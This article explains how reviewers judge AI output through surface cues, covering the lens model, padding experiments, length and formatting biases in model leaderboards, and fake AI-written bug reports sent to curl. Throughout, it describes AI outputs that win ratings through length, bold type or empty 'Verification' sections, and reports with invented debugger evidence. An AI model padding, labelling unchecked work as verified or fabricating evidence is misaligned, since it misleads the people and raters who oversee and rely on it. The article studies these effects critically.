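# How people judge the quality of AI-generated output, and which surface cues mislead them

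## Judging what cannot be fully checked

People who use AI systems to write reports, answer questions or produce code have to decide whether the output is good enough to act on, and they seldom have time to check all of it. Suppose a manager has ten minutes to review an AI-written market report with thirty references. Even if she used all ten minutes to check the references, she would have twenty seconds for each, which is enough to see that a title sounds relevant but not to open the source and find the cited passage. As the reviewer, she must accept, correct or reject the report on partial evidence.

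A reviewer of an AI-generated market report can see at once that it is long, has a sensible order, gives references for its figures and sounds confident. She also needs to know whether the market-size figure is right, whether the most important competitor is missing, and whether the sources support the sentences that cite them. A surface cue is a feature that a reader can see without checking the content, such as the heading "Risks". Substance is the part of an output that is correct, relevant and would change what the reader believes or does. An example is a real pending regulation under that heading that she didn't know about and that makes her postpone a product launch. She can see the heading at a glance, but she can only infer whether the regulation is real. If she infers wrongly and approves a report whose central figure is false, the result is a false positive, which is a wrong output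 that a reviewer accepts as right.

### The lens model

Psychologists had a framework for this sort of inference long before AI could write reports. Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to study visual perception, in which a person has to infer an object's size and distance from the image on the retina. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the original idea to his colleague Fritz Heider and credit Kenneth Hammond with applying the model to professional judgement in 1955.

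In the model, the cues lie between the criterion and the judgement. The criterion is what the judge wants to know but cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather, a patient's intelligence or the quality of a report. She can observe the cues, and she sees the criterion only through them, as if through a lens.

A cue's validity, which Brunswik called "ecological validity", is how strongly the cue is related to the criterion, and cue use is how strongly it is related to the judgement. Researchers usually express both as correlations, where 0 means no relation, 1 means a perfect one, and a negative value means that one quantity falls as the other rises. Accuracy, which these researchers call achievement, is the correlation between judgement and criterion.

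How much a judge uses a cue need not match the cue's validity, which depends only on the things being judged. A banana's colour is a highly valid cue to its ripeness, but a sticker has almost no validity, since ripe and unripe bananas are about equally likely to carry one. A shopper who picked bananas by their stickers would be relying heavily on a worthless cue. Validity also holds only for a given set of things. In a shop where the staff put stickers only on ripe fruit, the same shopper would do very well.

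Hammond's 1955 study shows how researchers measure this kind of judgment. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median accuracy was 0.47. In later work, Hammond and his colleagues called the given data "surface" and the inferred condition "depth". They called the region between them the zone of ambiguity, because one effect can have several causes. For example, a report can have thirty references because of wide reading or because of an instruction to include thirty.

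### Validity times use

The statistical form of the model is the lens model equation, which Tucker published in 1964. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give it as

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

Here $r_a$ is accuracy. $R_e$ is the predictability of the environment, or how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion. $R_s$ is the judge's consistency, or how well a weighted sum of the same cues predicts her verdicts. $G$ measures how closely her weighting matches the best one. $C$ is the correlation between what these sums leave unexplained in the criterion and in her verdicts, so it picks up any link between verdict and quality that a weighted sum of the listed cues misses.

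With a single cue the equation shrinks. $R_e$ becomes the validity of that cue and $R_s$ becomes its use. There is no weighting to get wrong, so $G$ is 1 as long as the judge reads the cue in the right direction. If nothing else links her verdict to quality, $C$ is 0, and what remains is

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{validity} \times \text{use}$$

Suppose that the manager leans heavily on how thorough a report looks, with a use of 0.8, and that among the reports she used to receive this look had a validity of 0.6. Her accuracy was 0.48. Now the reports come from a different kind of author and validity drops to 0.1. Her accuracy drops to 0.08. (These inputs are illustrative; nobody measured them.)

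An accuracy of 0.48 would be ordinary. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* pooled 29 studies with 1,032 people and found a mean of 0.42. Karelaia and Hogarth, using a larger collection and different inclusion rules, found 0.55. They drew on 259 task environments from 78 papers, though the journal version published a year later, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), gives the number of environments as 249. So the manager starts out about as accurate as people usually are at such tasks and ends up close to guessing. If quality and verdicts jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, she ranks two randomly chosen reports correctly about 66 times in 100 at an accuracy of 0.48, and about 53 times at 0.08.

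A long, orderly report still pleases her as much as before, and she signs it off with the same confidence. She could learn that something is wrong only from how her decisions turn out. Some evidence suggests that judges in general do not adjust their consistency to how well the cues predict the outcome. Across the environments that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, consistency correlated with predictability at only 0.08. However, that figure compares different people in different tasks and does not follow one person whose cues become less reliable. Kaufmann and colleagues also list uncertainty in the environment among the things that affect consistency.

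This report offers a dozen cues, but a judge may use only one, because people are poor at weighing many at once. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the match between the judge's weights and the right ones averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, note that beyond about three cues people tend to fall back on simplifying shortcuts, and their models include a judge who goes by a single variable. That variable can be a feeling that an onlooker couldn't measure, such as the judge's sense that "this looks thorough".

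Cues also add less information about quality when they are correlated with each other. Suppose three cues each correlate with quality at 0.4. If they are unrelated to each other, their sum correlates with quality at 0.69. If they correlate with each other at 0.8, as length, headings and references might when the same writing habits produce all three, their sum correlates with quality at only 0.43, barely more than one cue alone. A reviewer who treats them as three independent signs of quality will therefore give them too much weight.

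Actual checking enters through $C$. If the manager also looks up a few figures, and this gives a $C$ of 0.5, her accuracy is 0.72 with validity at 0.6 and use at 0.8. When validity falls to 0.1, her accuracy is still 0.38. If she then halves her use of the cue to 0.4 and $C$ stays the same, her accuracy rises to 0.50. Heavy use of a bad cue does harm partly because a verdict based mostly on appearance gives little weight to whatever else she knows, including the figures she looked up.

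The same arithmetic applies to people who are paid to rate AI output. Developers often ask a rater for a pairwise preference, a judgement of which of two outputs is better, with no score for either alone. They can use many such ratings to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings, and then use the reward model to train another model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a reward model, rate highly. Where human raters are too slow or too expensive, developers may use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person. If surface cues sway the verdicts of human raters, reward models or LLM judges, the one-cue formula gives a first estimate of how reliable those verdicts are.

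### Why the cues once worked

For most of the history of office work, the manager's habit was sensible, because a long, ordered, referenced document took its author days to write. Whoever found the thirty sources had probably read some of them, and writing a risk section meant thinking about risks for at least an afternoon. An author could fake all this, but faking it well took nearly as much work as doing it, so the document was what economists call a costly signal.

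Readers also seem to take effort as a sign of quality. In *The effort heuristic* (2004), Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues told some participants that a poet had spent 4 hours on a poem and others that he had spent 18. Those told 18 hours rated the same poem higher and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In a second experiment, participants tended to prefer whichever of two paintings they believed had taken 26 hours rather than 4. Self-described art experts relied on the hours about as much as novices did. A third experiment used pictures of medieval armour, and the supposed hours counted for more when the picture was blurred. That last result is the closest to the manager's position, because ten minutes is too short to see a long report clearly.

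Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments. They replicated the result with the paintings but not the one with the poem, and a revised second attempt at the poem experiment gave mixed results. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that participants inferred high quality from high effort only when the experimenters had brought to mind the idea that good art takes effort, and not when they had brought to mind the idea that it takes talent. So the inference from effort to quality is probably real but easy to suppress, and it depends on what the reader believes about how good work is made. The experimenters also told participants how many hours the work took, whereas the manager has to guess at effort from length and layout, and none of these experiments tested that guess.

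Effort is not proof of quality. In a small experiment in *Work More, Then Feel More*, participants put more or less effort into writing advertising slogans. Those who worked harder rated their own slogans higher (4.84 against 3.95), but 24 independent judges found no reliable difference, with averages of 2.54 and 2.48 on a seven-point scale.

### The argument from cheap generation

The case that AI systems break the old link between form and substance runs like this:

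1. While people wrote the documents, good form was expensive.
2. The authors who paid for it were mostly the ones who also did the work that makes a report right, so form went together with substance.
3. Reviewers therefore learned to rely on form.
4. A language model produces good form for almost nothing, and at the same price whether the content is right or wrong.
5. So form no longer separates good reports from bad ones, and its validity falls.
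6. Reviewers go on relying on it as before.

The manager's figure therefore falls from 0.48 towards 0.08. If she still approves the same share of reports, more of those she approves will be bad.

The premises about human authors rest on common experience more than on measurement. Even for human writing, the validity of form as a cue to substance was surely well below 1, since consultants and students padded their reports long before language models existed. The premise that models can produce polished text with little effort has a technical basis. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) points out in its review of earlier work that developers train language models on objectives such as predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), which reward coherence and plausibility over truth. A model can therefore write fluent, grammatical and convincing text that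 is wrong. This shows that form can come without substance, but not that the two are unrelated.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a cue loses its validity once it takes equal effort to produce in good and bad work. Effort was one reason form and substance went together, but there may be others. The obvious candidate is the model's ability. If better models write reports that are both more accurate and longer, length keeps some validity as a cue even though it takes no effort to produce.

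Whether this objection helps the manager depends on which reports she is comparing. Suppose two models supply equal numbers of reports, and length and quality are unrelated within each model's output. The stronger model's reports are on average both better and longer, each by twice the standard deviation within one model's output. When the reports are pooled, length correlates with quality at 0.5. A reviewer who prefers long reports will do fairly well with this mixed pile, because length helps her guess which model wrote each one. If all her reports come from one model, as is more usual in an office with a single subscription, length has zero validity as a cue to quality. It is also no help if she already knows which model wrote each report. The objection therefore refutes the claim that easy generation destroys validity everywhere, but it is little help to someone deciding whether a particular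 report from the model she always uses is right.

The remaining premise is that reviewers go on relying on form, but that habit can change. Cho and Schwarz's participants stopped inferring quality from effort as soon as they had another theory in mind, and reviewers could adopt the theory that the model writes at this length whatever it knows. Among the learning studies in their collection, Karelaia and Hogarth found that the most effective feedback was information about the task, such as how strongly each cue is related to the criterion. The manager rarely gets such information. If the launch fails, she may find out months later that one figure in one report was wrong, but that would not tell her how often long reports from this model are right. She could not work that out from ten minutes with a single report either.

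## Thoroughness and length

Thoroughness is how much of what matters to the task the author covered and checked. Length is only a surface cue to it.

### What thoroughness consists of

Thoroughness has three parts. Coverage is how many decision-relevant questions the output addresses. Depth of checking is how far the author went to verify the statements. Disclosure is whether the author tells the reader what was not done.

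Suppose the manager asks an AI system whether her company can start selling a home blood-pressure monitor in a neighbouring country in March. The answer depends on whether the monitor needs approval before sale, how long approval takes, whether the largest pharmacy chain will stock it, and whether the local price covers the costs.

One possible answer is 2,000 words long. It covers the history of the market, the ageing of the population and the company's strengths and weaknesses, and it advises the company to comply with local rules. It addresses only one of the four questions, whether the price covers the costs. It concludes that the price does cover them, based on a shipping rate from a single blog post that nobody checked, and it doesn't mention that the other three questions are still open.

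According to another answer, which is 200 words long, the monitor needs approval. Both the regulator's page and a testing laboratory put the wait at five months, so March is possible only if the company applied by October. The price covers the costs at the rates two carriers quote. The model found nothing public about what the pharmacy chain will stock, so the manager should call the chain's buyer. This answer addresses all four questions, settles three using sources the model compared, and makes clear that the fourth is unsettled. It is better than the long answer on all three parts of thoroughness, at a tenth of the length.

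Most of the long answer is padding, meaning material that could be cut without changing what a competent reader would believe or do. A short answer can be even worse ("Yes, March looks feasible"). Length does limit how thorough an answer can be, since no 200-word answer could deal with forty separate requirements, but an answer can be much less thorough than its length allows.

The manager would need her own list of the four questions to notice that the long answer skipped the approval time, because nothing on the page marks the gap. She also can't tell from a sentence whether a shipping rate came from a blog or from two carriers. She can see that the short answer discloses a gap, but if she judges by appearance, the disclosure counts against it, because the long answer appears to have no gaps.

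### Ten reviews with useless text added

To test whether readers reward length for its own sake, an experiment has to change the length and leave everything else alone. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) did this in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, using reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They chose ten papers, picked one review of each at random, and wrote a longer version of it by hand. They opened each text box with a sentence that repeated its heading, copied the summary into the sections on strengths and weaknesses, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers in words, and pasted in the paper's abstract. This raised the mean length from 268 words to 755.

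The 458 evaluators had relevant expertise but had not handled these papers. All had served at the same conference, 334 as reviewers and 124 as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviews of many papers. Each evaluator received one paper with either the original or the padded version of one review, assigned at random. They knew the study was about review quality but were not told that it concerned length. Each version of each review received about 23 ratings.

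On a seven-point scale, evaluators gave the original reviews an average of 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. The paper reports an effect size of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69). This is the probability that an evaluator who read the padded version of a review rated it higher than another evaluator rated the original, with ties counted as half. The padding added nothing useful, so the probability would be 0.50 if evaluators ignored length.

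Evaluators also rated four separate qualities on a five-point scale, and padding raised all four ratings. The rating for the statement "The review covers all the required aspects" rose most, by 0.83, which is about a fifth of the scale's range. The overall rating moved by about a tenth of its own range. Ratings rose by 0.37 for constructiveness, 0.31 for substantiation (whether the review supported its judgements well), and 0.25 for understanding of the paper.

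Coverage ratings rose the most, although Goldberg and colleagues had taken care not to change the content. This may be partly because of the kind of padding they used. If a reviewer had only ticked a box for the paper's soundness, the padded review included a sentence about soundness, so it mentioned more aspects without assessing any more of them. An AI-written report that has a paragraph on every expected topic but no findings looks thorough in the same way. Substantiation ratings rose less, but their rise is more surprising because the padding contained no new evidence.

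In lens-model terms, the experimenters set the validity of length to zero, and people still used it. Neither expertise nor having the paper to hand prevented this. The effect was somewhat smaller among meta-reviewers (0.39 points) than among reviewers (0.58), but there were few meta-reviewers and the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the trial is weak evidence that seniority helps.

No AI wrote any of the text in the trial. The trial measured how readers respond to extra words, and there is no obvious reason why that response should depend on who wrote them, though it might be stronger or weaker with AI output. The padding in the trial was crude, and an attentive evaluator could have noticed that the same summary was repeated. A language model can restate a point in fresh sentences, which makes the repetition harder to notice. But a reader who knows that a machine produced the text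 in seconds may discount its length, as Cho and Schwarz's results would suggest. The trial does not show which of these matters more.

The study has other limits too. Participants were volunteers and nothing depended on their ratings, so people with more at stake might read more carefully. Each evaluator saw only one version, and someone who had both side by side might have noticed that the longer one added nothing. The experimenters also tried only one degree of padding, a little under threefold on average, so we don't know whether the gain would grow, level off or reverse at tenfold.

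### Length in public model rankings

For AI text itself, the largest body of evidence comes from sites that rank models by popular vote. On Chatbot Arena a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Each vote is a pairwise preference, and the site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. The method can also take in other influences on the vote, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group behind Chatbot Arena, explains how to add length:

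$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(a - b + g\,d), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two models, $d$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $g$ is how much that difference affects the vote. A computer finds the strengths and the value of $g$ that best fit all the recorded votes. The site can then rank the models by strength alone, which is the same as predicting the votes with $d$ set to zero. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies the same idea to an automated judge, estimating which output it would have chosen if both had been equally long.

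Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning when their answers are equally long. LMSYS found a length coefficient $g$ of 0.249, so one unit of extra length raises the longer answer's chance to $\sigma(0.25)$, or about 56%. A model that would win 60% of the votes at equal length wins 54% if its answers are one unit shorter than its opponent's. If they are two units shorter, it wins 48% and looks like the weaker model.

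LMSYS starts from the relative difference in length between two answers, which is the length of answer A minus the length of answer B, divided by the sum of the two. Lengths of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then "normalizes" this number, but its post doesn't include the formula. The usual procedure is to divide by the standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical relative difference between two answers on the site. LMSYS probably did this, since it writes in the post that style coefficients need proper normalizing before they can be compared.

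The size of the effect depends on whether the relative difference in length is divided by its standard deviation. Answers of 2,000 and 200 words have a relative difference of 0.82. Without the division, the longer answer would win about 55% of votes between equal models. With a standard deviation of 0.3 (a made-up figure), the two answers would be 2.7 units apart and the longer one would win about 66%. So "56% per unit" is a modest effect for an ordinary pair of answers and possibly a large one for an extreme pair.

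Later studies have estimated the same coefficient on other sites. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected over 12,000 votes in spring 2025 on models that search the web before they answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, had researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature, and the data run to January 2026. *SciArena* also quotes a figure for Vision Arena, where the models work with images as well as text.

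| Site | Who votes | Length coefficient | Longer answer's chance, equal models, one unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | General public | 0.249 | 56% | LMSYS |
| Vision Arena | General public | 0.27 | 57% | Quoted by Zhao and colleagues |
| Search Arena, 2025 | General public | 0.334 | 58% | Miroyan and colleagues |
| Search Arena, factual lookups only | General public | 0.156 | 54% | Miroyan and colleagues |
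| SciArena, to January 2026 | Researchers | 0.141 | 54% | Zhao and colleagues |

The length coefficients are all positive, across different voters, tasks and generations of models. Comparing their sizes is less reliable. If each team divided by the standard deviation in its own data, one unit represents a different length gap on each site. The coefficient also depends on which other variables are included. On Chatbot Arena, it was 0.267 when LMSYS controlled for length alone and 0.249 when it also controlled for formatting.

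Zhao and colleagues take their low figure as a sign of reduced length bias and more reliable votes. Their voters differed from the public, since the first 102 were researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training. But the site also told the models to write plain text without formatting and gave both models the same retrieved passages, which may have left less for a longer answer to add. Any of these differences could lower the coefficient. Expertise may not explain the low figure, because Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators were researchers too, and useless text impressed them a good deal.

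SciArena also reports that a second expert agreed with the first in 82% of 400 test comparisons. That is good evidence that the votes were not random but no evidence against length bias, because two judges who both like long answers will often agree for that reason.

Even a modest length coefficient can reorder a ranking when the leading models are close. On Chatbot Arena in August 2024, controlling for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 8th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th. On SciArena, the top two models, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, were 25 points apart. If SciArena uses the usual scale for such ratings, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, a coefficient of 0.141 comes to about 24 points per unit of length, which is almost the gap between first and second place.

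Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, runs another ranking. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives the effect of length as win rates. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (The two rates need not add up to 100% because users could also declare a tie.) These raw rates exaggerate the effect of length because they also include any difference in quality between models that write a lot and models that write little. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

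In the same report, users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. The company suggests that they may read the delay as a sign that the model is thinking harder, but allows that some unmeasured factor could explain the preference. If the suggestion is right, this is another example of the effort heuristic.

Little evidence is newer than the SciArena figure. The *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena, the site that grew out of Chatbot Arena, runs into October 2026 but gives no updated length coefficient. It records that in August 2025 the site returned its search ranking to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 the site added terms for two further biases, one of them a preference for the answer on the left. The values in the table therefore describe how voters reacted to models from 2024 and 2025.

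### When longer answers really are more complete

Voters may be right to prefer longer answers. An answer that covers four questions usually needs more words than one that covers a single question, so a voter who wants all four covered will tend to pick the longer answer even if they don't care about length.

Some evidence supports this reading. On Search Arena, the length coefficient for factual lookups was less than half the overall figure. Voters seem to adjust to what the question needs, since a second paragraph is of little use to someone who asks for a date but may be welcome to someone who asks for an analysis. The SciArena team also had four researchers try several research tools for an hour each. On exploratory questions, the longer reports from OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research products sometimes held more useful information. When the team examined 200 votes involving o3, the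 site's top model, they identified broader coverage as one of its strengths.

The Bradley-Terry calculation handles one version of the problem. If strong models write more than weak ones, the strength terms absorb the difference, and $g$ reflects cases where the gap in length between two models' answers was larger or smaller than usual for that pair. But the calculation doesn't account for variation within each model's output. A model writes fuller answers to some questions than to others, and its fuller answers may also be better.

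Suppose one group of voters cares only about completeness. Each unit of completeness shifts its votes by 1 (on the scale inside $\sigma$), and each extra unit of length happens to bring 0.25 units of completeness. A second group cares only about length, and each unit of length shifts its votes by 0.25. An analyst who records lengths and votes but doesn't measure completeness will find a length coefficient of about 0.25 for both groups. Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't help the analyst distinguish the first group, which judges well, from the second, which is easily fooled.

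LMSYS acknowledges this in its post, describing the analysis as observational and giving the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Miroyan and colleagues also call their results correlational. The same difficulty affects rankings corrected for length. If voters are like the first group, setting the length difference to zero removes credit that a model earned for complete answers. A model that drops in the rankings when a site controls for length may have been padding its answers or answering more of the question.

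Ayers and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to compare ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions with physicians' answers, and the clinicians mostly preferred ChatGPT's. Kabir and colleagues (2024) had programmers read ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. The programmers sometimes preferred ChatGPT's answers because they seemed comprehensive, and overlooked errors in them. The AI answers were much longer than the human ones in both studies, so neither shows how much of the preference was due to length. Both studies tested early versions of ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest.

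Goldberg and colleagues' trial separated length from completeness by adding deliberately useless text. The longer versions were no more complete, so their higher ratings must have come from the extra text itself. The trial does not show how often long documents deserve their higher ratings when nobody has padded them.

Maddi and Miotti (2023), in *On the peer review reports*, matched peer reviewers' reports with 58,093 published articles and looked at how often other researchers later cited each article. After controlling for the journal's impact factor, the field, the year, funding and several other factors, they found that articles with longer reports received more citations in eight of nine statistical models. The relation held only among reports of more than 200 words. They attribute it to longer reports asking for more changes, which improve the article. They warn that the reports came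 from a database to which reviewers may prefer to submit their better work. Citations are also a rough measure of quality.

These two findings are compatible. Among ordinary reviews, longer ones probably contained somewhat more useful content, so an editor who favoured them would have done better than chance. When someone tripled a review's length without adding any content, readers still favoured the longer version. How well length indicates quality therefore depends on why a review is longer, and readers seem poor at telling that from the text.

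How much of the voting coefficient for AI answers reflects useless length is still unknown. To find out, a voting site would need to run the same kind of experiment, padding a random half of the answers with text that adds nothing and counting how many more votes they get. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on length.

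## Headings, lists and labelled sections

Long AI-written answers usually have headings, bullet points and bold phrases, and readers can take these, like length, as signs of care. But people call an answer "well structured" for three different reasons.

Formatting is how the text looks, including its bold type, bullets and tables. Removing it doesn't change the words. Organisation is the order and grouping of the content, such as putting the recommendation first or keeping everything about approval in one place. Removing the formatting doesn't change the organisation, but shuffling the paragraphs does. A label is a heading or stock phrase, such as "Verification", "Risks" or "Edge cases considered", that implies the author did some work.

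Labels mislead readers more than bold type or organisation does, because only a label can be false. If a section is headed "Verification" and nobody verified anything, the heading leads the reader to believe, wrongly, that the work was checked. Bold type may draw her eye to a wrong figure, but it doesn't imply that anyone checked the figure. Organisation is safer because she finds out whether the order helps her as soon as she uses it.

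### Two ways to write "Verification"

Suppose the answer about selling blood-pressure monitors abroad ends like this:

> **Verification.** We cross-checked all figures against multiple reliable sources and reviewed the calculations for accuracy. We also considered edge cases.

Another version ends like this:

> **Verification.** We recalculated the profit per monitor using the more expensive carrier, which charges €6.40 a parcel instead of €5.90. Profit falls from €4.10 to €3.60. We did not include the cost of returns.

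The first section would fit any report on any subject. It contains no figure, source or result, so the manager has nothing to look up. With the second, she can look up the carrier's price and do the subtraction herself. She also learns that the calculation leaves out returns, which might cost enough to change her decision. The second section could still be untrue, since a model can invent a carrier's price as easily as a cross-check, but she could catch an invented price in two minutes.

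A heading such as "Verification" is weak evidence that a model checked its answer if the model often writes the heading without checking. In a made-up example, a model checks half of its answers and includes a "Verification" section in 95% of the checked answers and 90% of the unchecked ones. Seeing the heading raises the probability of a check only from 50% to 51%. If a named test with a result appears in 80% of the checked answers and 10% of the unchecked ones, seeing one raises the probability from 50% to 89%.

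Merely mentioning topics also raised the coverage ratings of Goldberg and colleagues' padded reviews, and a language model can produce the same effect when asked. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to rewrite an answer so that it "sounds comprehensive" and mentions more topics without giving enough detail about any of them.

### What voters reward

The largest recent body of evidence on formatting comes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare answers from two unnamed models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models, using the same Bradley-Terry method as Chatbot Arena. They counted the bold phrases, headings, list items, code blocks and emoji in each answer and estimated how differences in these counts correlated with winning.

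Bold text had the strongest association with winning. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19.0% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which models wrote the answers and for the other kinds of formatting. If the two models are equally strong, that raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. The corresponding increases in odds were 9.1% for headings and 6.6% for lists.

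These estimates depend heavily on what else the analysis includes, because the features tend to occur together. When the researchers analyzed headings without the other kinds of formatting, the estimate was 22.3%. When they added length and measures of language, the estimate for bold fell to 11.0%, and the estimate for lists was no longer distinguishable from zero. So there is good evidence that voters tend to choose answers with this kind of formatting, but much weaker evidence about the effect of any one bullet point.

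When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting, Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd place to 24th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th.

The data don't show that the corrected ranking is fairer. Models that used more formatting also tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60), perhaps because better models present their answers more clearly. The researchers compared both rankings with seven tests of ability that don't rely on votes. If votes for formatting were pure error, removing their influence should have brought the ranking closer to the test results. Instead, the corrected ranking matched slightly worse on all seven, though none of the differences was statistically reliable. This evidence is weak because each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models, and the broadest one left out GPT-5.3, one of the models whose rank changed a lot.

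Voters also seem to care whether the formatting suits the request. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. The researchers sorted the requests by keyword and did not validate the sorting, so this result is only suggestive.

The association with bold was 30.1% when users voted after a single question but only 7.4% when they voted after two or more. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they know the answers better. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have had different questions or reasons for asking.

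None of this is direct evidence about labels, because the analysis counts a "Verification" heading the same way as a "Background" heading. The votes also can't show whether readers who like a layout are better at noticing mistakes in text that uses it.

### Looking for planted errors

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested both which formats people prefer and how well they find errors in them. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic problems, and present each solution in six formats. They kept 27 problems for which the answer was right in all six formats. Then they planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked 50 people, recruited in classes at their university, which step, if any, was wrong. Each participant saw all six formats in random order.

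| Format | Favourite overall | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step by step | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then filled in | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

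The most popular format put a plan first, and people using it found the planted error 57.1% of the time, compared with 95.5% for plain steps. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats but check better with simpler ones.

The data support part of this. The favourite format beat plain steps by only 13 people to 11, which could easily be chance. Of the 50 participants, 31 chose one of the three more structured formats, but those were half of the formats on offer. People also located 90.5% of the errors in solutions divided into smaller problems, even though that format has plenty of structure. Participants most often named it as the best format for locating errors, and they were nearly right. But it also had the highest rate of false alarms, where people judged a correct solution to be wrong. Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study,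 so a handful of people could account for the gaps between the false-alarm rates.

The formats differed in length and wording as well as layout because each came from its own prompt, and the errors in the factual questions appeared in only two of the six. The results therefore suggest that a plan at the top can make a solution look easier to check without actually making checking easier, but they don't show that structure hides mistakes. Only 60% of responses to the plan-first format identified any change of approach in the solution, although the format separates the plan from the work that follows.

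A smaller experiment shows that readers can miss a contradiction between two labelled parts of an answer. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with a ChatGPT answer split into an analysis and a conclusion. The researchers made seven of the answers wrong by changing the conclusion and leaving the analysis as it was, so a reader who compared the two had a good chance of noticing the problem.

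Participants correctly judged right answers about 71% to 81% of the time, depending on length. They correctly judged wrong answers 25% of the time when the answers were short, 54% when they were medium and 31% when they were long, even though sound reasoning appeared directly above the wrong conclusions. In written comments, some participants noticed that the conclusion didn't follow, but they often deferred to it anyway.

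The result for medium length is uncertain because the seven wrong answers were split across three lengths. Each group had only two or three questions, and those in the middle group may just have been easier. The study also had no version without the labelled parts, so we can't tell whether the labels caused the mistakes. But it does show that including an "analysis" section was not enough to make people use it.

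### Reports of flaws that did not exist

A careful reader can at least notice that the first "Verification" section is vague. That check would not have caught the fabricated reports that the curl project had to deal with, because they were full of detail.

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and many devices depend on it. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 real ones. In *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2024*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg put "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-written reports, at roughly 7% of submissions. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) put it at about 20% and wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

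The bad reports had titles in the same style as the good ones. One was "Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in strcpy() Leading to Remote Code Execution". According to LWN, a news site that covers free software, Stenberg said in a talk that "every report is labeled critical".

His slides for *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026) list the signs of such a report, including perfect English, excessive politeness, emoji and a "bullet point bonanza". One report they describe named a faulty function in curl's code, showed a session in a debugger (a tool for watching a program run) and gave the contents of the processor's registers at the moment of the crash. The function did not exist, the crash never happened, and the session and register contents were made up.

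This report named a test and gave a result, which is what made the second "Verification" section better than the first. Its details let the maintainers look for the function and find that it wasn't there. But a specific claim only helps a reviewer who follows it up, and that takes time. Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. That comes to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report, on a team where some members may have only three hours a week for curl.

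The project tried several remedies. According to LWN, Stenberg added a form that asked people to declare any use of AI, but they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. By February 2026, he estimated in his slides that 30% to 70% of submissions were slop, though he noted that the exact rate was hard to assess. The project closed the bounty completely on 1 February.

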